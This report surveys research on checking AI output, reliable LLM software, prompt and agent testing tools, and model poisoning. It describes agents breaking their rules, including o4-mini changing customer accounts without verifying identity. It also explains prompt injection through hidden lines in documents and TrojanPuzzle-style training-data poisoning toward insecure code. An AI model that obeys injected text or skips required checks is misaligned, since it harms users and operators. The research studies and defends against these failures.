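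These are useful signs, but the counts are small, with only twelve people per group. People can also feel more confident without catching more errors, and because everyone finished every task, the experiment couldn't show whether the steps prevent wrong answers. More than half of the participants had at least moderate programming experience, and the tables were small enough to check by eye.

### ColDeco and the case for co-audit

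A user can also check a program by looking at the data it produces along the way. *COLDECO* (Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to calculated columns, new columns that a program fills in from existing ones. As Microsoft noted when it introduced COLDECO, people filter and sort tables by these columns, so one misunderstood request can affect everything they do next.

ColDeco helps users inspect the code by splitting a solution into helper columns, each showing an intermediate result. It can also reduce the table to a few summary rows that represent interesting cases. If a program extracts surnames from full names, for example, a helper column might show how it divided each name, and the summary rows might include a name with three parts as well as the usual two.

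In the study, 24 people each used the two features, separately and together, to judge whether AI-generated programs were correct. They found both features useful and preferred having them together. They especially liked the helper columns but wanted to know how ColDeco chose the summary rows. The choice matters because a user who checks only those rows will miss any error that appears elsewhere.

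*Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023) gave the name "co-audit" to tools that help people check AI-generated content, and made the general case for them. Its twelve authors, all at Microsoft Research and including Zorn, argued that warning people to check AI output becomes less useful as the output grows more complex, because a long summary, a table or a program is hard to check without help. Developers were already working hard on prompts, which affect the model's input, while co-audit deals with its output. Gordon and colleagues considered co-audit essential wherever quality matters and errors have consequences, as in many spreadsheets.

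Their principles for designing these tools were preliminary, and the argument depends on how well the tools work. The tools have to help people catch the errors that matter, and people won't check the code unless checking takes less effort than doing the work by hand.

### Do people still need to check?

All of this research used models from 2022 and 2023, which were far weaker than today's. A current model is much less likely to confuse the host of a game with its winner. After using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Mollick (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that its remaining weaknesses were harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors or made-up facts.

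The research group Epoch AI has tested AI models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. In October 2026, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra…*). The models tended to rely on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

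Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to leave the checking to the model that did the task. But these tests come from one employer and cover a small set of tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, counted 11 in the October round. The tests measure the quality of whole pieces of work, so they give little evidence of how often a current model gets a spreadsheet formula wrong.

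*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) studied business users who reviewed AI-generated data analyses. They often missed serious flaws, including many that required no technical knowledge to recognize. The researchers then divided the AI's responses into clear steps and offered alternatives for each decision. This helped, but many participants still struggled to reason through the steps and alternatives.

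That result is a problem for co-audit, because the add-in and ColDeco both depend on showing people the steps. Translating code into plain English removes one obstacle, but the user must still judge whether each step makes sense for the question. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, more of the checking will be of this kind.

### Teaching people to work with AI

Education is one possible response. *Empowering the Future Workforce* (Amini, Korth and colleagues, 2025) makes recommendations for US government, industry and universities. Zorn was one of its five authors. The CRA's education committee worked on the paper with CRA-Industry, another CRA committee, which Zorn had helped to found. The paper states the views of its authors and the CRA, not those of the authors' employers.

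The group mainly argues that AI education should extend well beyond computing departments, and that students in every field should learn what AI can and can't do and how to interpret its responses critically. The paper proposes "X+AI" courses, which would teach AI as part of another subject, and more funding for community colleges, professional training and small businesses that lack the money to adapt. It also recommends research on how people and AI can work together, with less emphasis on replacing jobs.

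Amini and colleagues expect new kinds of work as well as widespread job losses. They cite a survey of 4,702 chief executives, 45% of whom believed their companies would not be viable in ten years if they continued on their current path. They also cite an analysis of more than half a billion job advertisements, which found that the skills employers wanted were changing faster in occupations more exposed to AI. This is evidence that employers expect change and have begun to ask for different skills, but it doesn't show which kind of training works.

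The group favors training in lasting skills such as systems thinking, data literacy, critical analysis and experimental design over training in particular software. It wants companies to help retrain contractors and other outsiders as well as their own employees. It also wants government to support general training not tied to any one company's products, although two of the five authors work for IBM and Microsoft, which sell AI products.

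## Making software built on language models dependable

Co-audit tools assume that a person will look at what the model produces, but many programs call a language model without anyone checking its output. In *AI Software Should be More Like Plain Old Software*, an essay published in April 2024 on a blog for computer architects, Berger and Zorn (2024) asked what it would take to trust such programs. They used "AI software" for programs that call a language model while running and "plain old software" for programs that don't.

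### What AI software gives up

Berger and Zorn argued that software that relies on a language model gives up guarantees of robustness, privacy and security that researchers spent decades building into ordinary computer systems. Their example is the "execute bit", which lets hardware separate code from data. The processor does not run anything in memory marked as data, which stops many attacks that inject code.

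A prompt has no such separation. A developer may write "summarize this document" and attach the document, but the model receives both as one stretch of text. If the document contains the sentence "recommend this product instead", nothing reliably marks it as data, and the model may follow it as an instruction. Anyone who can get text in front of the model can try this attack, called prompt injection, perhaps by sending an email or publishing a web page.

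Berger and Zorn wanted to rebuild the layers of a computer system with AI software in mind. They described four:

- The model predicts what text comes next, one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word.
- The inference engine runs the model. It holds the prompt and accepts one basic command, "generate next token", much as a processor keeps its place in a program and executes the next instruction.
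- The controller limits which tokens the model may generate, as an operating system bars ordinary programs from certain processor instructions.
- The prompt runtime assembles the final prompt, adds material from documents or the web where needed, and reads and checks the result.

The controller limits which tokens the model can choose at each step. If the output must be in JSON, a common format for passing data between programs, the controller rules out tokens that would break the format, so the model can't produce a badly formed answer. The controller can also restrict the model to word-for-word passages from a document, which guarantees that a quotation is real, though not that it is relevant.

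### A program in one sentence

The essay's example of AI software is a single sentence that asks a model, given a research paper and the name of an organization, for five people there who would be interested in reading the paper. This works well enough in a chat window, because the user can spot a strange answer and ask again. But Berger and Zorn pointed out that automation is supposed to remove that kind of review.

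Suppose a university used the sentence to run an overnight service that emailed each new paper to the five people the model named. The model might return only four names, or put them in a paragraph that the mailing program can't read. It might name someone who left years ago or never existed. An author could hide a line in the paper telling the model to always include a certain dean. Or the model could name five real staff who have no interest in the subject, and the service would keep sending them papers.

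The proposed layers would help with some of these failures. A controller could force the output into a list of exactly five names, and a prompt runtime could fetch the staff directory and reject anyone not in it. The directory check would not reject the dean, who works there. It also could not establish whether the five people would want to read the paper, and Berger and Zorn acknowledged that existing mathematics can't express a requirement like that.

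For such cases they pointed to AutoMan, an earlier project that paid people online to answer questions a program couldn't and used statistics to decide when to trust the answers. They expected similar techniques to help with language models, and also expected it to help to have several models each check a different aspect of correctness. DieHard's vote among copies of a program worked in much the same way, but it relied on the copies failing in different ways, whereas language models trained on much the same text may well give the same wrong answer.

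### Which remedies caught on

Controlling the format of a model's output caught on quickly. *Prompts are Programs* (Guy, de Halleux and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up essay that Zorn co-wrote that October, described two tools for this as effective: OpenAI's JSON mode and Pydantic validators, which check that data has the right structure. The first essay had also promoted Guidance and LMQL, two languages for writing prompts with explicit constraints, and the second still presented them as efforts in the right direction.

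There was less progress on standardization. Berger and Zorn wanted a standard token-by-token interface between the model and the software above it, like the instruction sets that have let processors and programs develop separately for 40 years. They suggested the AI Controller Interface, then a new project, as a candidate. Six months later, Guy and colleagues wrote that there was still no accepted standard for representing prompts or even for building them into applications.

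Prompt injection also remained a problem. In 2025, Zorn and three colleagues released a tool for testing prompts. They used a commercial service to filter out malicious inputs and followed best practice in marking off the parts of each prompt, but they still listed prompt injection among the tool's limitations.

### Are prompts programs?

Guy and colleagues were mainly concerned with the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a developer writes once and the software sends to the model with every new input. A system prompt can be reused and shared, unlike a solution reached by chatting with a model, and it is much like a function in ordinary code. In their example, the prompt takes a sentence and a word from it and returns a label for the word's part of speech. If other software depends on that label, the prompt needs the same testing, debugging and maintenance as any other code.

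Prompts differ from conventional programs in that the models that run them are less predictable. The same prompt can give different results on two runs of the same model, and its results are even less predictable across models. Developers often want to switch models to save money or get better answers, so Guy and colleagues expected prompts to need "continuous tweaking". They suggested that a prompt might have to include versions for several models, as Apple's universal binaries include versions of a program for different processors.

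Developers' accounts support both parts of this argument. For *Prompts Are Programs Too! Understanding How Developers Build Software Containing Prompts* (2024), Liang, Lin and colleagues interviewed 20 people who had written prompts for use inside software. The researchers agreed that such prompts are programs, but found that writing them differs from ordinary development in almost every activity. A prompt is both the requirements and the code that meets them, which are separate in ordinary software. Programmers can often trace a fault to a single line of code, but the developers interviewed mostly tried to fix prompts by trial and error.

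The participants had written a median of ten such prompts, yet 11 of the 20 weren't always confident that they understood how the model would respond. Nine put worked examples in their prompts to improve the results, while three avoided them because the model copied them too closely. One developer who wanted simple explanations of code asked for text that a sixth grader could follow. The explanations were too long, so the developer added that sixth graders don't like reading, which made the explanations shorter.

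Liang and colleagues recruited most of their participants through their own networks and open-source communities, and warned that findings about how models behave may not last. Prompts may well be less fragile with current models, but better models don't make English more precise. The paper opens with computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's 1979 suspicion that machines programmed in our native languages would be "as damned difficult to make as they would be to use".

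A deeper problem for the analogy is that "correct" is harder to define for a language model's output. A sorting function either sorts the list or it doesn't, but a summary can be better or worse, and two good summaries may share hardly any sentences. Software engineers may therefore have to change their idea of correctness. Berger and Zorn's stated goal, AI software that "just works" for the user, allows for such a change.

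In *Agents as Software*, Barke and Murali (2026) wrote, "Determinism is not the goal". Ordinary software already hides unpredictable machinery, such as a garbage collector, behind a predictable interface by limiting what the machinery may do, without making it behave identically every time. On this view, a developer should state which outputs are acceptable and check for those. The analogy with programs then holds only for properties that somebody can write down.

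### PromptPex: turning a prompt into tests

PromptPex, the testing tool from 2025, is built on this idea. Its name comes from Pex, a Microsoft tool that generates tests for ordinary programs. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) uses the part-of-speech prompt as its running example. The prompt instructs the model to return only the label, such as "NN" for a noun, or "Unknown" if no label on its list fits. GPT-3.5 Turbo often put "Output:" in front of the label, and even GPT-4o sometimes added an explanation. Either addition could break a program that expects only the label.

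PromptPex uses GPT-4o for every step except running the tests:

1. It describes what counts as valid input. Here that is a sentence and a single word from it. The original prompt never mentioned single words, so this step can show a developer that the prompt doesn't cover "ice cream".
2. It extracts rules for the output, such as "return only the label without any additional text". Each rule must be possible to check without seeing the input.
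3. It writes the opposite of each rule. The opposite of "return only the label" might be "return the label and its full name".
4. It generates test inputs for every rule and every opposite, keeping to the description of valid input. The opposites push it toward awkward cases, such as the word "play", which can be a noun or a verb.
5. It runs the tests on whichever models the developer is considering.
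6. It compares each output with the original prompt and reports whether the output complies, with a reason.

The developer can edit the description and the rules before any tests are generated. This step is useful even without the tests, because the rules often expose gaps in the prompt. For example, a prompt for sorting news stories into categories left unclear whether a story about Google's quantum computers should count as technology or business.

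The last step checks for compliance, a much weaker standard than correctness. The judge does not receive the test input, so a model that answered "NN" for every word would pass. Someone must still supply the correct labels to find the wrong ones.

#### How well the tests worked

Sharma and colleagues tried PromptPex on eight public prompts. The prompts were for tagging words, sorting news, formatting text as a web page, imitating Shakespeare, simplifying a sentence, extracting two kinds of information from text, and writing instructions for an image generator. They ran the tests on GPT-4o mini and three small models that a developer can run locally.

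For comparison, they had GPT-4o write tests directly from each prompt, without first extracting any rules. They revised these instructions several times and asked for valid, varied and difficult tests, so the baseline was a serious competitor. A test counted as better if it made a model break the prompt's rules. The average failure rates were:

| Model | PromptPex tests | Baseline tests |
|---|---|---|
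| GPT-4o mini | 8% | 1% |
| Gemma 2 | 13% | 11% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 28% | 16% |
| Llama 3.2 | 51% | 50% |

PromptPex was ahead of the baseline for every model, by an average of 5.5 percentage points. The paper calls this consistent, but of the 32 combinations of prompt and model, PromptPex found more failures in 18, the baseline found more in 7, and the other 7 were ties. One prompt, which extracts companies, people and topics from a text, accounts for more than half of the total lead. Without it, the average lead falls to about 3 points.

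The opposites of the rules were worth adding because tests based on them caused 8.5 points more failures than tests based on the rules themselves. However, about a quarter of the failures were less useful because they came from inputs that the prompt was never meant to handle.

The experiment is also limited because Sharma and colleagues ran each test only once on each model, and the same prompt can give different results on different runs. Another weakness is that GPT-4o both wrote the tests and judged the outputs, so its errors in interpreting a prompt could affect both steps.

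PromptPex looks more useful for choosing a model. On the part-of-speech prompt, Llama 3.2 failed 90% of the tests, while Qwen 2.5, also a small model, failed 2%. A developer could learn from this that a small local model is good enough for the job, at least at following the format.

### From single prompts to agents

PromptPex tests one prompt with one input. Much AI software now consists of agents, in which a language model works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a booking system. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) introduced AgentPex, a tool that extends the method to agents. It extracts rules from the agent's instructions, then checks a record of everything the agent did against those rules.

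In one example, an airline customer with seven reservations asks an agent to cancel any duplicates. The agent cancels the right two, and the benchmark gives it full marks, but AgentPex gives it 85 out of 100. The agent sent messages to the customer while using a tool, which its instructions forbade, and said the itinerary "now makes more sense" despite a rule against subjective comments. It also never checked that the cancellations had gone through, which is the most serious of the three faults because a booking system can fail without reporting an error.

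Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least one rule in 48 of the 58 tasks it completed perfectly according to the benchmark. Most of the violations AgentPex found in this model's work were of one minor kind, writing to the customer and using a tool in the same message. Another model, o4-mini, made a rarer but much more serious mistake, changing a customer's account in seven cases without first verifying who the customer was. A count of broken rules doesn't distinguish between these violations, so developers also need to know how serious each one is.

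AgentPex checks each kind of rule separately. This is close to Berger and Zorn's idea of several models checking different aspects of correctness, but AgentPex uses one model, GPT-5 mini, for all the checks. People reviewed 13 of the violations it reported and found no false alarms. AgentPex can't replace checking the outcome, because at the threshold the team reported, its score for following output rules flagged only 48% of the tasks that had failed.

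The comparison with programs also fits agents less well than it fits single prompts. Barke and Murali noted that an agent may rewrite its own plans or instructions while it runs, so it may no longer match what the developer tested. A rule may depend on a judgment, such as whether food is rotten, that only another fallible model can make. The record of what happened can also be ambiguous. If one agent lends a file to another, two reasonable logs may show different holders at the same moment, and a rule against sharing files would be broken according to only one of them.

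### Tampered models and the question of AI risk

All of these tools take the model as given. Hojjat Aghakhani led a team including Zorn and Robert Sim of Microsoft that studied what happens if someone tampers with a model's training data. *TrojanPuzzle* (2023) found that the tampering can steer code assistants toward insecure suggestions, and that standard screening of the data may miss it. The paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024.

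Zorn's public statements about the risks of AI mostly concern software that is unreliable or that an attacker can turn against its users. He was already interested in the wider effects of technology in 2016, when the slides for his PLDI keynote, *Programming Languages and Technical Disruption*, listed well-being, stability and trust as its subjects. The slides also present "DeepPLDI", billed as the first paper for the conference written by a neural network, which had learned from 304 files of earlier papers. In 2024 he and Berger ended their essay with the hope that AI software would become "even more robust, secure, and safe" than plain old software, but they didn't say what "safe" covers beyond the other two. The 2025 paper on education that he co-wrote raised the loss of jobs as another concern.

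None of this work addresses loss of control, the possibility that people could no longer correct or stop an AI system. A brief search, which didn't include news archives, found no statement by Zorn on that subject from 2025 or 2026. His closest work is the AgentPex paper, which discusses how designers should separate commands an agent must obey from advice. By "willful disobedience" in the title, Sharma and colleagues mean only that an agent departs from some of its instructions, not that it rebels. They accept that this can be desirable, as when an agent skips a required calculator and does a simple sum correctly. They propose that developers replace one long prompt with structured policies that mark which rules are mandatory.
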